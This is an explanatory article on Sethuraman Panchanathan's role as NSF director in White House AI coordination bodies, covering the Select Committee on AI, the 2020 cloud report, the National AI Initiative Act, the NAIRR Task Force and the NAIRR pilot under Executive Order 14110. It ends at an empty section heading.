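# Sethuraman Panchanathan's role in White House AI coordination bodies

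## The NSF director's seat on the White House AI committee, 2018–2020

Sethuraman Panchanathan is a computer scientist who directed the US National Science Foundation (NSF) from June 2020 to April 2025. Under a 2018 charter, the NSF director also co-chaired the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a group of senior officials that coordinated AI research across the federal government. In the same years, Congress and the White House gave NSF more and more AI duties, for which its director was responsible. Panchanathan inherited the committee seat from France Córdova, the previous director. Officials several ranks below the co-chairs wrote much of what the committee published.

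### NSF, OSTP and the council that links them

NSF is an independent federal agency that funds fundamental research and education in the non-medical sciences and engineering. *NSF, Federal Partners Update National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan*, an NSF release that ran in AIwire in 2019, gives the agency's annual budget as $8.1 billion. NSF received more than 50,000 competitive proposals a year and made about 12,000 new awards. A small share of the budget went to AI. According to AIwire's *U.S. Forms AI Brain Trust*, NSF put its spending on university AI research in 2018 at more than $100 million a year.

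The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) is the White House office that advises the president on science and leads coordination between agencies. Congress created it in 1976, after President Nixon abolished the earlier advisory structure. The office is small. Congress gave it about $5.5 million for fiscal year 2020, and in February 2020 it had 71 staff, including 34 "detailees", civil servants on loan from other agencies (Blevins 2023, *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*, Congressional Research Service).

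OSTP is too small to run federal science by itself, so it works through the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), a Cabinet-level body that President Clinton established by executive order in 1993. The president formally presides over the council, but Blevins reported that it rarely meets with the president or Cabinet-level officials present, and that OSTP staff and detailees do its work together with agency employees. Congress appropriates no money directly to the council. Participating agencies cover its operating costs, about $18 million in fiscal year 2018.

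Most of the activity happens in committees. Agency heads generally sit on the senior committees by virtue of their office, so a new director takes the previous director's seat without a separate appointment. The heads meet occasionally and assign tasks. Deputies and program officials in the subcommittees and working groups below them write the drafts, and the finished document comes out under the council's name.

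The White House's 2020 web page on the council lists six standing committees and two special ones. The NSF director co-chaired five of the eight, including the AI committee. The other four dealt with science, science education, research environments, and the "science and technology enterprise", which covered matters such as technology transfer and research infrastructure. For all five, the page gives the NSF co-chair's title but no name.

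### The Select Committee under Córdova

OSTP announced the Select Committee on May 10, 2018, at a White House meeting on AI with several dozen industry executives. Michael Kratsios, who led technology policy at OSTP, later said his office had proposed the committee, according to Defense One's *Here's What the White House's AI Committee Will Focus On* (2018). The National Science and Technology Council's charter for the committee put OSTP, NSF and the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) in charge, and it lists the NSF director as a co-chair. The members were senior research officials from the Commerce, Defense and Energy departments and the intelligence community, and representatives of White House offices.

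The charter describes an advisory body meant to help agencies plan AI research together, identify shared priorities, encourage programs and partnerships, and widen outside researchers' access to federal data and computing. The committee could also help clear documents from groups it sponsored. The charter mentions no budget and no power to overrule an agency.

Córdova held NSF's seat when the committee first met in June 2018, alongside Kratsios and DARPA's director, Steven Walker. At that meeting, the committee set up the Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee to handle operations and implementation. Defense One described the subcommittee's members as deputies and assistant directors. Erwin Gianchandani, a senior official in NSF's computing directorate, was one of its four leaders from the start, two years before Panchanathan joined the agency.

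At the second meeting, on November 30, 2018, the senior officials discussed public comments on the government's 2016 plan for AI research, according to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). They then gave "tasking guidance" to the subcommittee and to a separate working group on AI, which was responsible for drafting the new version. The new plan appeared in June 2019 with eight priorities, seven carried over from 2016 and one added on partnerships between government and the private sector. NSF's release about the plan quoted Córdova as co-chair of the Select Committee and Jim Kurose, the head of NSF's computing directorate, as a co-chair of the subcommittee.

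President Trump's *Executive Order 13859*, signed on February 11, 2019, launched the American AI Initiative, a government-wide strategy for AI research and use, and made the Select Committee its coordinator. The order gave the co-chairs the power to decide which agencies had to carry it out. Agencies that gave educational grants also had to tell the co-chairs each year how they would prioritize AI in their fellowship programs.

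The order also required the NSF director, four Cabinet secretaries and the head of NASA to give AI projects priority on high-performance computers, to the extent appropriate and lawful. It gave the Select Committee 180 days, until August 10, 2019, to send the president recommendations on the use of cloud computing in federally funded AI research. The committee missed that deadline by fifteen months.

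### Panchanathan's appointment

Panchanathan grew up in Chennai, India, and earned a doctorate in computer engineering at the University of Ottawa in 1989. He moved to Arizona State University in 1997. He founded a center there whose researchers use AI and machine learning to help people with disabilities, for example through wearable devices that pass information by touch (National Science Foundation, *Leader of AI breakthroughs, champion of innovation and inclusivity*). He later became the university's research chief. From 2014 until the spring of 2020 he sat on the National Science Board, which governs NSF, and chaired its strategy committee. President Trump nominated him as director in December 2019, and the Senate confirmed him unanimously on June 18, 2020, for a six-year term (ASU Now, *ASU research and innovation leader Sethuraman Panchanathan confirmed as NSF director*, 2020). He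 started work on June 23.

Córdova's term ended in March 2020, and Kelvin Droegemeier, the director of OSTP, served as acting director of NSF until Panchanathan took over in June (Ambrose 2020, *Panchanathan Takes Up Baton as NSF Director*). For about three months, Droegemeier headed two of the three organizations that led the Select Committee, although Kratsios held OSTP's seat on it. DARPA's seat also changed hands, and by November 2020 Kratsios was the only one remaining of the three co-chairs who had opened the first meeting in 2018.

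Ambrose interviewed the new director in July 2020. Panchanathan described a vision for NSF with three "pillars": drawing more Americans into science, keeping the country's global lead, and advancing the frontiers of research. The published interview covers immigration, research security and a bill to expand NSF, but not the AI committee.

### The cloud computing report of November 2020

The National Science and Technology Council published its overdue *Recommendations for Leveraging Cloud Computing Resources for Federally Funded Artificial Intelligence Research* on November 17, 2020, when Panchanathan had been in office for just under five months. The report is a good example because it opens with a full list of the officials responsible.

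Machine learning needs a great deal of computing power. Researchers can use machines owned by their university or a federal laboratory, or they can rent capacity from a commercial cloud provider. Renting is quicker than buying and gives access to newer hardware, but cloud systems differ in how users access them and how the software runs, and few researchers had been trained to use them. The committee also noted that indirect costs, the overhead added to research grants, can bias the choice between local machines and the cloud. A statute stopped some agencies from revising the indirect cost rates.

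The committee made four recommendations:

1. Agencies that support AI research should run pilot projects on commercial clouds and share the results. The Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee should report to the Select Committee on these pilots every year.
2. Within 90 days, the subcommittee should set up a task force on training researchers to use cloud platforms. The task force should publish its findings within 180 days.
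3. Within 90 days, the subcommittee should set up a task force on identity management and single sign-on, meaning one login that opens several systems.
4. Within 90 days, the subcommittee should set up a task force on ways to let AI software run on different companies' clouds without custom changes for each.

All three 90-day deadlines applied to the subcommittee, and none of the four recommendations assigned a task specifically to the NSF director. The 90 days ended on February 15, 2021, almost four weeks after President Biden took office, so the outgoing administration was in effect giving instructions to its successor.

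NSF did appear in the report as an agency with a pilot already running. Its computing directorate had funded an organization to act as an intermediary between academic researchers and cloud companies. The organization negotiated partnerships with the providers, helped NSF allocate computing time, managed accounts, trained users and gave technical advice. The pilot began before Panchanathan became director. OSTP's November 2018 update had already listed NSF's cloud access program among recent announcements.

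The committee wrote that as pilots like this one grew, they would help policymakers judge the feasibility of a "National Research Cloud" for AI research and education. The phrase came from John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had argued for such a cloud earlier in 2020. The committee did not endorse the idea, but it asked the subcommittee to plan an evaluation of federal spending on commercial clouds, partly to find out whether a national cloud would be viable. Congress soon took up a closely related proposal in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which called for a task force on a shared national resource for AI researchers.

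The front pages of the National Science and Technology Council's report sort the people involved by role:

| Official | Post in November 2020 | Part in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Kratsios | US chief technology officer | Select Committee co-chair; signed the letter to the president |
| Sethuraman Panchanathan | Director, NSF | Select Committee co-chair |
| Victoria Coleman | Director, DARPA | Select Committee co-chair |
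| Lynne Parker | Deputy US chief technology officer | Subcommittee co-chair; writing team |
| Erwin Gianchandani | Deputy assistant director for computing, NSF | Subcommittee co-chair; writing team |
| Stephen Binkley | Principal deputy director, Energy Department's Office of Science | Subcommittee co-chair |
| Charles Romine | Laboratory director, National Institute of Standards and Technology | Subcommittee co-chair |

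Kratsios alone signed the letter presenting the recommendations to Trump. The writing team had eight members from seven organizations and included none of the Select Committee's co-chairs. NSF's writer was Gianchandani. Panchanathan's name appears once, in the list of co-chairs, as does Coleman's. Either may have read drafts, asked for changes or approved the final text, and a co-chair would normally have some say before a document went out under the committee's name. But the front pages show only that Panchanathan held the title of co-chair. Nextgov's *Interagency Committee Issues Recommendations for Using Cloud to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence* (2020) credited the committee and its three lead agencies without naming any of the co-chairs.

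### What became of the recommendations

Twenty months later the subcommittee published a follow-up, the National Science and Technology Council's *Lessons Learned from Federal Use of Cloud Computing to Support Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which shows that it had clearly acted on the first recommendation. During 2021 the subcommittee collected common problems and good practices from the agencies' cloud projects. It also worked with Internet2, a nonprofit technology group, which held three meetings that August and September between about ten federal agencies and the largest cloud companies (Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft).

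Several pilots had grown by then. A program at the National Institutes of Health supported more than 2,700 academic and medical institutions. After a year of running its own cloud service, the US Geological Survey had supported 29 uses of AI. Four of the first were in regular operation, including a system that identifies bat species from sound recordings. NSF's pilot, CloudBank, gave academic researchers access to several commercial providers, but the follow-up includes no usage figures for it.

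The other three recommendations fared worse. The follow-up repeats all four but does not mention the three task forces, whose 90-day deadline had passed seventeen months earlier. It describes the problems assigned to them as unresolved. Checking users' identities and arranging their sign-on still caused bottlenecks, a shortage of trained people remained "a critical limiting factor", and moving work smoothly between different companies' clouds was part of the subcommittee's "vision for the future". The subcommittee may have moved the task forces' work to the Internet2 meetings, which covered training and technology among other things, but the follow-up does not record this. Most likely, the task forces never formed.

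All eight members of the 2020 writing team returned for the 2022 follow-up, despite a new president and new leadership at OSTP, and two more people joined them. Gianchandani again co-chaired the subcommittee and served as one of the writers, although he had been promoted at NSF to lead its directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships. The follow-up was published in the subcommittee's name, so its front pages list no Select Committee co-chairs, and Panchanathan does not appear in it.

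## The National AI Initiative Act and the rotating co-chairs, 2021 to mid-2023

The National AI Initiative Act became law on January 1, 2021, as part of the annual defense authorization. Until then, the Select Committee had operated under a charter and an executive order, both of which a president could change at any time. The Act gave a coordinating committee for AI a statutory basis for ten years. It also made NSF's role as co-chair temporary and gave the NSF director several duties that applied whether or not NSF was co-chairing.

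### The co-chair rule

The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020), requires the OSTP director to create or designate an interagency committee for federal AI programs. Under section 9413, the OSTP director is always one co-chair. The director selects the other from the Commerce Department, NSF or the Energy Department to serve "on an annual rotating basis."

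This gave NSF a weaker position than it had under the 2018 charter, which made the agency's director a co-chair without rotation. If the three agencies took equal turns, NSF would hold the position one year in three, and its representative did not have to be the director. The Act does not set the order of the rotation or the date of the first turn. DARPA, which had supplied a co-chair since 2018, is not among the eligible agencies.

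Section 9413 gives the committee four main jobs:

- Coordinate AI research, education and workforce training across the agencies.
- Write a strategic plan by January 1, 2023, and update it at least every three years. The plan has to include metrics for evaluating how the agencies carry out the initiative.
- Propose a coordinated AI budget each year to the Office of Management and Budget, which assembles the president's budget request.
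- Report to Congress on AI spending within 90 days of each budget request, with a breakdown for six departments and agencies, including NSF. Fifteen congressional committees receive the report.

The committee could propose a budget but could not move money between agencies. In that respect it was still an advisory body, as it had been in 2018, although it now had deadlines.

OSTP used the existing Select Committee instead of creating a new one. In January 2021, shortly before President Trump left office, the White House announced that the committee would be "expanded and made permanent" and serve as the senior interagency body under the Act. The announcement did not mention the rotation or explain what would happen to the current co-chairs, including Panchanathan.

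### The Initiative Office

The same announcement launched the National AI Initiative Office, which the Act places under OSTP. The OSTP director appoints its head, and other agencies may lend it staff. The White House described the office as "overseeing and implementing" the national AI strategy, but its statutory duties are more modest. Section 9412 requires the office's director to provide technical and administrative support to the interagency committee and an outside advisory committee, act as the government's point of contact on AI, conduct regular public outreach, and spread useful results among the agencies.

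Lynne Parker, who helped write the 2020 cloud report, was the first director of the Initiative Office. She still held the post in December 2021, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2022 Budget* (2021). She had left by the autumn of 2022. The council's *Supplement to the President's FY 2023 Budget* (2022), dated that November, names Arati Prabhakar, the new head of OSTP, as the office's director.

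Panchanathan held no post in the Initiative Office. As NSF director he could lend it staff, and as a co-chair of the Select Committee he could use the office's support, but its head reported to OSTP.

### NSF's duties and the money for them

Other parts of the Act assign duties to the NSF director by title. Section 9451 requires the director to fund research and education in AI. NSF was to make grants that universities could use to recruit AI faculty, paying a new professor's salary for up to three years. It was to offer fellowships of up to a year for scholars in law, ethics and the social sciences to start work on technology ethics. It was also to run a five-year trial of quick grants for fast-moving subjects, starting with AI, using short proposals and internal review. After a National Academies study of ethics in computing research, the director had to report to Congress on options for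 requiring an ethics or risk statement from grant applicants.

Congress authorized $868 million for this work in fiscal 2021, rising each year to $1.055 billion in fiscal 2025, or about $4.8 billion over five years. An authorization only sets a ceiling. The money comes through separate appropriations, and NSF did not get the full sums. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the AI chapter of its fiscal 2023 budget request, lists actual AI spending of $702 million in fiscal 2021, 81 percent of the authorized amount. For fiscal 2023 the administration requested $734 million for the agency, 77 percent of the ceiling, so Congress was not solely responsible for the gap.

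The comparison is rough and probably too favorable to NSF, because the agency's totals cover everything it counted as AI, including research institutes that come under a different section of the Act. The budget chapter describes many education programs, from school computing to graduate traineeships, but it does not mention the faculty recruitment grants, the ethics fellowships or the quick-grant trial. NSF may have budgeted for them elsewhere.

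Section 9431 requires the NSF director, subject to available funds, to run a program that supports a network of AI Research Institutes. Each institute works on one sector, such as agriculture or health, or on a problem common to many AI systems, such as trustworthiness. It must bring together public and private organizations. The first award lasts five years, and the funding agency can renew it for five more after a new review. The director must also connect the institutes through the Artificial Intelligence Leadership Network. Other agency heads may also fund institutes. The section sets no funding amounts.

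NSF started work on the institutes in fiscal 2019 and made the first awards in 2020, before the Act gave the program a legal basis. By the end of fiscal 2021, NSF had funded 14 institutes, each expected to receive up to $20 million over five years. The Agriculture Department had funded four more through the same program. NSF expected to make seven further awards in fiscal 2023, with new partners including the Defense Department and IBM.

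### The NAIRR Task Force

The NSF director's most specific assignment was in Section 9415, which required him to establish, in coordination with OSTP, a task force on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared system that would give researchers and students computing power, data sets, and the training to use them. A few weeks earlier, the Select Committee's cloud report had left open the idea of a national research cloud. Academic computer scientists had also been pressing for more support. The Computing Community Consortium, which represents them, gave "significant input" to the policymakers drafting the Act, according to a post on its blog, *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (Wright, 2021).

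The Act set the membership at twelve, with four each from government, universities and private organizations. It named the directors of OSTP and NSF, "or their designees", as co-chairs. When NSF and OSTP announced the members on June 10, 2021, both co-chairs were designees, Parker for OSTP and Erwin Gianchandani for NSF. The other members included Fei-Fei Li, who had helped propose the research cloud, and Andrew Moore of Google.

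Manish Parashar, who ran NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure, which is responsible for shared research computing, replaced Gianchandani as co-chair in October 2021 and stayed to the end. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a policy adviser in the Initiative Office, replaced Parker in August 2022. Neither report lists Panchanathan as a member.

Panchanathan's part was to introduce and endorse the work. He co-signed the letters to the president and Congress at the front of both reports, first with Alondra Nelson, then performing the duties of OSTP director, and later with Prabhakar. In each letter they thank the Task Force's members for their time, as officials receiving a report would. The White House's *The Biden Administration Launches the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (2021) quotes him as "delighted" that NSF would co-chair. When the interim report came out in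 May 2022, he said in an NSF statement that AI "must also stand for accessibility and inclusion". Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023) reports that at the final meeting in January 2023 he called the roadmap instrumental to American leadership in AI research and said NSF was proud to support the project. None of these statements deals with the cost of the resource or who should run it. Parker and Parashar, rather than Panchanathan, explained the interim report's contents to Federal News Network.

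### What the Task Force proposed

The NAIRR Task Force wrote the interim report after seven public meetings and 84 responses to a request for comment. It proposed a network of computing and data services from many providers, which researchers would reach through a single portal. Several federal agencies would pay for the resources, and an independent nongovernmental organization would manage them day to day under a board of governors. Some services would be free and others would carry a fee. An ethics review would cover both the resources and the research done with them. Parker described this report as the "what" and left the details of implementation to the next one.

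*Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the NAIRR Task Force's final report, recommended that one agency serve as the administrative home, with an office to fund and oversee the outside operator. Nextgov reported that the Task Force wanted this agency to be NSF. A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies, co-chaired by the Initiative Office, would set the direction. NSF would therefore have held the contract with the operator but shared control of strategy. An NSF official had co-chaired the group that recommended NSF, although the agency was a natural choice because it already funded supercomputers and cloud access for universities.

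The Task Force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that, $2.25 billion, would buy computing, data and other resources in three rounds of $750 million, two years apart. Each round would last six years, so newer equipment would arrive while the old was still in use. The operator would need $55 million to $65 million a year, and outside evaluation another $5 million. The average cost, about $430 million a year, would have been more than half of what NSF spent on AI in 2021, although the Task Force wanted Congress to spread the money across several agencies.

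Users would have to be based in the United States or affiliated with an American organization. Universities, nonprofits, and startups or small businesses would qualify. The system would have an open zone for ordinary research and a secure one for legally protected data. The buildout would run in four phases, the first of which required Congress to authorize and fund the resource. The Task Force also proposed an optional pilot to get some resources to researchers sooner, and NSF pursued that option after the 2023 executive order.

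### Three rotating co-chairs

The Select Committee published its strategic plan in May 2023. Opposite Prabhakar, whom it lists as "Chair", the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) lists three "Rotating Co-Chairs":

| Official | Post |
|---|---|
| Laurie Locascio | Under secretary of commerce for standards and technology |
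| Sethuraman Panchanathan | Director, NSF |
| Geraldine Richmond | Under secretary for science and innovation, Energy Department |

This does not quite match the Act, which provides for the OSTP director and one other co-chair at a time. Perhaps OSTP listed everyone in the rotation without noting whose year it was. Or it may have let all three agencies share the role throughout, in which case there was little rotation in practice.

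Other documents do not settle the matter. The opening rosters of the 2021 and 2022 budget supplements list the chair of the National Science and Technology Council, the head of the Initiative Office and the leaders of the computing research subcommittee, but no co-chairs of the Select Committee. In its fiscal 2023 budget request, from the spring of 2022, NSF wrote that its director "co-chairs" the committee. That could mean 2022 was NSF's turn, or budget staff may have carried the sentence over from the years of the old charter. An official biography from 2024 lists several of Panchanathan's interagency posts but not this one, which is weak evidence because official biographies are selective.

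NSF described Panchanathan as a co-chair in 2022, and he was a co-chair of some kind in May 2023. It is not known which year, if any, was NSF's formal turn. Meeting records might have answered the question, but the Select Committee consisted of government officials, so the open-meeting rules for federal advisory committees did not apply to it. The Task Force, which had outside members, was a federal advisory committee and held eleven public meetings.

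The plan kept the eight strategies from 2019 and added a ninth, on international collaboration. OSTP had asked for public comments in February 2022 and received more than 60 responses, most of which touched on ethics or safety. Staff drafted the plan, as they had the cloud report. The writing team had 27 members, ten of them from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Locascio headed. The only member from NSF was Michael Littman, who ran its division for information and intelligent systems. None of the Select Committee's four leaders was on the team. Gianchandani was still a co-chair of the Machine Learning and AI Subcommittee.

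### How far the agencies carried out the Act

The plan includes a page of metrics, as the Act required. They include the amount invested in AI research and in education, the number of programs that involve several agencies, and the number of federally supported sites for testing AI. Three of the seven main measures concern the NAIRR: how much the government invests in it, how many people use it, and how many data sets it offers. In May 2023 the NAIRR was still a proposal, so all three stood at zero or close to it. The plan sets no targets for any of the seven. Most of them count money or activity, so an agency could do well on them even if its research improved nothing. On investment in AI research, NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, reported a 19.2 percent increase in the fiscal 2024 budget request.

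The Act assigned the outside review to the National AI Advisory Committee, whose members are experts appointed by the secretary of commerce from universities, companies and civil society. One of its tasks is to judge the initiative's progress against the Select Committee's metrics. It could hardly do so in its first report, NAIAC (2023), which came out in the same month as the metrics. The advisory committee had started work only in May 2022, four months after that report was due.

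Dates give a simpler test. The Act set a deadline for most of the main documents, and the agencies missed nearly all of them:

| Requirement | Due | Done |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint the NAIRR Task Force | May 1, 2021 | Members announced June 10, 2021 |
| First annual report on AI spending | August 2021 | December 2021 |
| First report of the outside advisory committee | January 1, 2022 | May 2023 |
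| Interim NAIRR report | Within 12 months of the appointments | May 2022 |
| Second annual report on AI spending | June 2022 | November 2022 |
| Final NAIRR report | November 2022 | January 2023 |
| Strategic plan | January 1, 2023 | May 2023 |

Only the interim NAIRR report was on time. The Task Force, which NSF and OSTP led jointly, delivered its final report about two months late. The Select Committee's strategic plan was more than four months late, and its annual reports, which OSTP folded into an existing budget document on computing research, were three and five months late. OSTP was mainly responsible for the committee's delays, since its director was the only permanent co-chair and its Initiative Office staffed the committee. OSTP had three leaders in the two years before the plan was due, while Panchanathan led NSF throughout.

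## NSF's tasks under the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, five months after the Select Committee released its strategic plan. The order covered AI safety, civil rights, jobs, immigration, privacy, research and the government's own use of AI. It directed over 50 federal bodies to take more than 100 actions, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024).

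*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), the full text of the order, names the NSF director in ten of its tasks and lists the director as a member of a new White House council. The order assigned the duties on testing and reporting by AI developers to the Commerce Department, partly through its National Institute of Standards and Technology, and to the Energy Department.

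### The ten tasks

Panchanathan was to lead seven of the ten tasks. Another department led each of the other three and had to work with him. The table converts the order's time limits from days to dates. Most of the results come from the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), a summary for the order's first anniversary.

| Task | Lead | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a pilot of the NAIRR | NSF | January 28, 2024 | Launch on January 24, 2024 |
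| Fund at least one Regional Innovation Engine that prioritizes AI | NSF | March 28, 2024 | Ten Engines, seven with some AI focus |
| Set up at least four new AI Research Institutes | NSF | April 22, 2025 | Two by October 2024 |
| Fund a research network on privacy | NSF, with Energy | February 27, 2024 | Announcement by February 26, 2024 |
| Look for uses of privacy technology in other agencies and prioritize research that helps them adopt it | NSF | June 26, 2024 | $23 million grant program |
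| Apply the results of a US–UK privacy prize | NSF | None | No separate result in the summary |
| Prioritize AI education and workforce training in existing programs | NSF | None | EducateAI initiative |
| Start a pilot program to train 500 new researchers by 2025 | Energy, with NSF | February 27, 2024 | Training under way in October 2024 |
| Help make test environments for AI available | Commerce, with Energy and NSF | July 26, 2024 | Complete, according to the White House |
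| Write a Global AI Research Agenda | State and the US Agency for International Development, with Energy and NSF | October 29, 2024 | Complete, according to the White House |

The White House reported that agencies had finished every first-year task on schedule. The administration was assessing its own work, but separate announcements support the claim for most of NSF's tasks. Four of the tasks that Panchanathan led had deadlines before the order's revocation in January 2025, and NSF launched a program on or before each date. Agencies had missed nearly every deadline under the Initiative Act, but those were harder to meet because the Act mostly required groups of officials to agree on reports. The order required one agency to start programs, some of which NSF had already prepared.

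The order told NSF to fund a Regional Innovation Engine that "prioritizes" AI. An Engine is a partnership of research institutions, businesses and other groups in one region, which NSF funds to turn research into local industry. NSF announced its first ten Engines three months after the order, about two months before the deadline. It could hardly have run a national competition in that time, so the selection was almost certainly under way before the order. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) gives the Piedmont Triad Regenerative Medicine Engine as its example. This Engine received $15 million for two years, with up to $160 million possible over a decade, to develop medical treatments. It fits the requirement only loosely, because AI is just one of the tools it uses.

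NSF made less progress on the AI Research Institutes. The order cited 25 existing institutes and called for at least four more. On September 18, 2024, NSF announced two, both for astronomy. NSF and the Simons Foundation, a private funder of science, each committed $10 million per institute. The $20 million total for each was about what earlier institutes had received, at half the usual cost to NSF. The White House's anniversary summary lists no other new institutes. The deadline for the remaining two was three months away when President Trump revoked the order.

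### Privacy research and training

Three of the tasks concerned privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people analyze or share data without exposing the individuals in it. One example is encryption that lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. The order's reasoning was that AI makes it easier to identify people from scattered data and infer their habits.

The Department of Energy's *NSF and DOE Establish a Research Coordination Network* (2024) came out one day before the deadline for the privacy network. The grants went to the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that planned to bring together experts from universities, companies, government and civil society to develop good practices.

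The second privacy task required Panchanathan to consult other agencies about where they could use these technologies and to prioritize research that would help them do so. NSF launched its grant program, Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice, on the day of the deadline, according to ML Strategies' *Federal Agencies Continue to Take Action on AI Pursuant to AI EO* (2024). The program funds work on specific uses and places to test them, so it addresses the research requirement. The evidence for the consultation is weaker, because the White House summary covers it only in a general statement that agencies had completed everything.

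The order put the Energy Department in charge of training 500 researchers, which the department did through its national laboratories. In October 2024 the White House described the 500 as a goal for 2025 but did not say how many had finished training. NSF's own education task had no target. The agency's EducateAI initiative helped fund teaching about AI from primary school to undergraduate level.

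### The White House AI Council

Section 12 of the order created the White House Artificial Intelligence Council to coordinate AI policy across the government and make sure agencies carried it out on time. Bruce Reed, the president's deputy chief of staff for policy, chaired the council. The order lists 28 other members by office, including the NSF director, any of whom could send someone else in their place.

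The Council differed from the Select Committee in several ways:

- **Subject.** The Select Committee coordinated research, education and training. The Council dealt with AI policy in general, from immigration to civil rights.
- **Members.** Senior research officials sat on the Select Committee. Most of the Council's members were Cabinet secretaries, heads of agencies or members of the president's senior staff.
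- **Leadership.** The OSTP director led the Select Committee, and NSF had at least a turn as co-chair. On the Council, both directors were ordinary members under a political adviser.
- **Legal basis.** Congress required a committee of the Select Committee's kind. The Council existed only by order of the president.

The order does not mention the Select Committee, which kept its duties under the Initiative Act. The order set up another council, under the White House budget office, for the agencies' own use of AI.

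Reed convened the White House AI Council on January 29, 2024, the day after the first large group of deadlines. The agencies reported that they had completed all the 90-day tasks, including the NAIRR pilot. The White House's announcement does not list attendees, so it is unclear whether Panchanathan was there. He had helped lead the Select Committee in setting research priorities, but at the Council, NSF now reported on work that the president had assigned.

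### The NAIRR pilot

NSF's largest task was the NAIRR pilot. The order gave Panchanathan 90 days to launch it in line with the NAIRR Task Force's recommendations. He could choose which agencies to work with, and within 45 days of the order's signing their heads had to report to him on the computers, data and expertise they could contribute. The Select Committee's charter had given its co-chairs no comparable authority over other agencies.

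On November 7, 2023, eight days after Biden signed the order, NSF brought together agencies, universities and companies to start designing the pilot. It opened on January 24, 2024, and was to run for two years, according to IAPP's *US NSF launches AI research compendium project with industry backers*. NSF had ten federal partners, including the Energy and Defense departments, NASA and the National Institutes of Health. Its 25 partners outside government included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic, NVIDIA and several nonprofits.

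Among the partner agencies, the Energy Department kept Summit, an older supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in service longer. The Agriculture Department offered data from its farm census, and DARPA offered data sets from its research programs. Partner companies supplied cloud computing, access to their models, software and technical help.

NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* describes four parts:

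- **NAIRR Open** gave researchers access to computing, data and models through a single portal.
- **NAIRR Secure**, which the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department led, was for research that needed extra privacy and security.
- **NAIRR Software** looked for ways to make tools and platforms work together, a problem that the 2020 cloud report had assigned to one of its task forces.
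- **NAIRR Classroom** supported teaching and training.

The pilot's Open and Secure parts followed the two zones in the Task Force's design. NSF ran the pilot itself, while the Task Force had wanted an independent organization to manage the full resource.

Researchers and educators based in the United States applied through the portal. *NSF Launches AI Research Infrastructure Pilot* (Taylor, 2024) reported that the first round, which closed on March 1, 2024, offered time on six government-funded systems: four NSF-funded systems in Illinois, Texas and Pittsburgh, a set of experimental AI machines at Argonne National Laboratory, and Summit. NSF planned a broader call that spring covering everything the partners had contributed, including the companies' resources. At first it gave priority to research on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" and to uses of AI in health, the environment and infrastructure.

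By late July 2024, the pilot had made awards to more than 80 research teams, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). By the end of October, the total had passed 150 teams in 34 states. In the meantime, the number of federal partners had risen from ten to twelve.

*U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, an article by Bates for NSF, describes some of the pilot's projects. Doctoral students at the University of Utah tested whether compressed language models, which are cheaper to run, remain accurate and trustworthy. A group at the University of Illinois used CloudBank, NSF's existing cloud program, to make science videos accessible to deaf students. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry, received 5,000 hours on a Texas supercomputer to train AI that models how proteins interact.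 Southern Oregon University, which has little computing equipment, used the pilot to teach undergraduates the basics of machine learning.

The pilot also served scientists like Baker, who already had strong reputations and, presumably, other ways to get computing time. The Oregon course is closer to the Task Force's original purpose of spreading access.

### Size and dependence on donations

The pilot was far smaller than the Task Force's $2.6 billion proposal. That money was mostly for buying new resources, while the pilot mainly shared machines and services that already existed. An exact comparison is difficult because neither NSF's launch announcement nor Bates's article gives a total value for the contributions. As a rough indication of scale, the pilot supported about 150 projects in its first nine months, while NSF makes about 12,000 new awards in an ordinary year.

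The order could not provide new funding because only Congress can do that. Congress cut NSF's fiscal 2024 budget by 8 percent, to about $9 billion, according to McKenzie (2024), a reporter at the American Institute of Physics. The Task Force's plan would have used nearly 5 percent of that budget each year if NSF had paid for all of it.

Outside experts mostly wanted the pilot to be larger and more permanent. Abdallah, a university research official who testified to the House Science Committee in early 2024, called the two-year pilot a "commendable initiative" but said that AI research needed long-term planning and funding.

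The donations brought a different risk, because companies chose what to give and the order did not oblige them to continue. A University of Michigan project on materials for energy storage, for example, relied on services from NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI. Some donors also built the kinds of AI models whose safety the pilot was meant to study, so researchers might have hesitated to criticize a company that was supplying their tools. NSF's accounts contain no evidence that a donor interfered with a project or withdrew support, and at least the first round depended on government machines.

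NSF presented the companies' role as an advantage, expecting the partnerships to produce commercial uses of AI and economic growth. It agreed with the critics about the pilot's size, calling it "a proof of concept to ignite the level of investment needed" for the full resource. It was also paying for Horizon, a new supercomputer in Texas, which it expected to begin operating in 2026 with 100 times the AI capacity of NSF's largest existing system.

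IBM, one of the donors, used its statement at the launch to endorse the CREATE AI Act, a bill to establish the NAIRR permanently in law, and to call for full public funding. The bill failed in the Congress that ended in January 2025, according to NYU's *NAIRR 'Essential' to maintain US leadership in AI, experts say*. The two-year pilot was then half over.

### Panchanathan's public case

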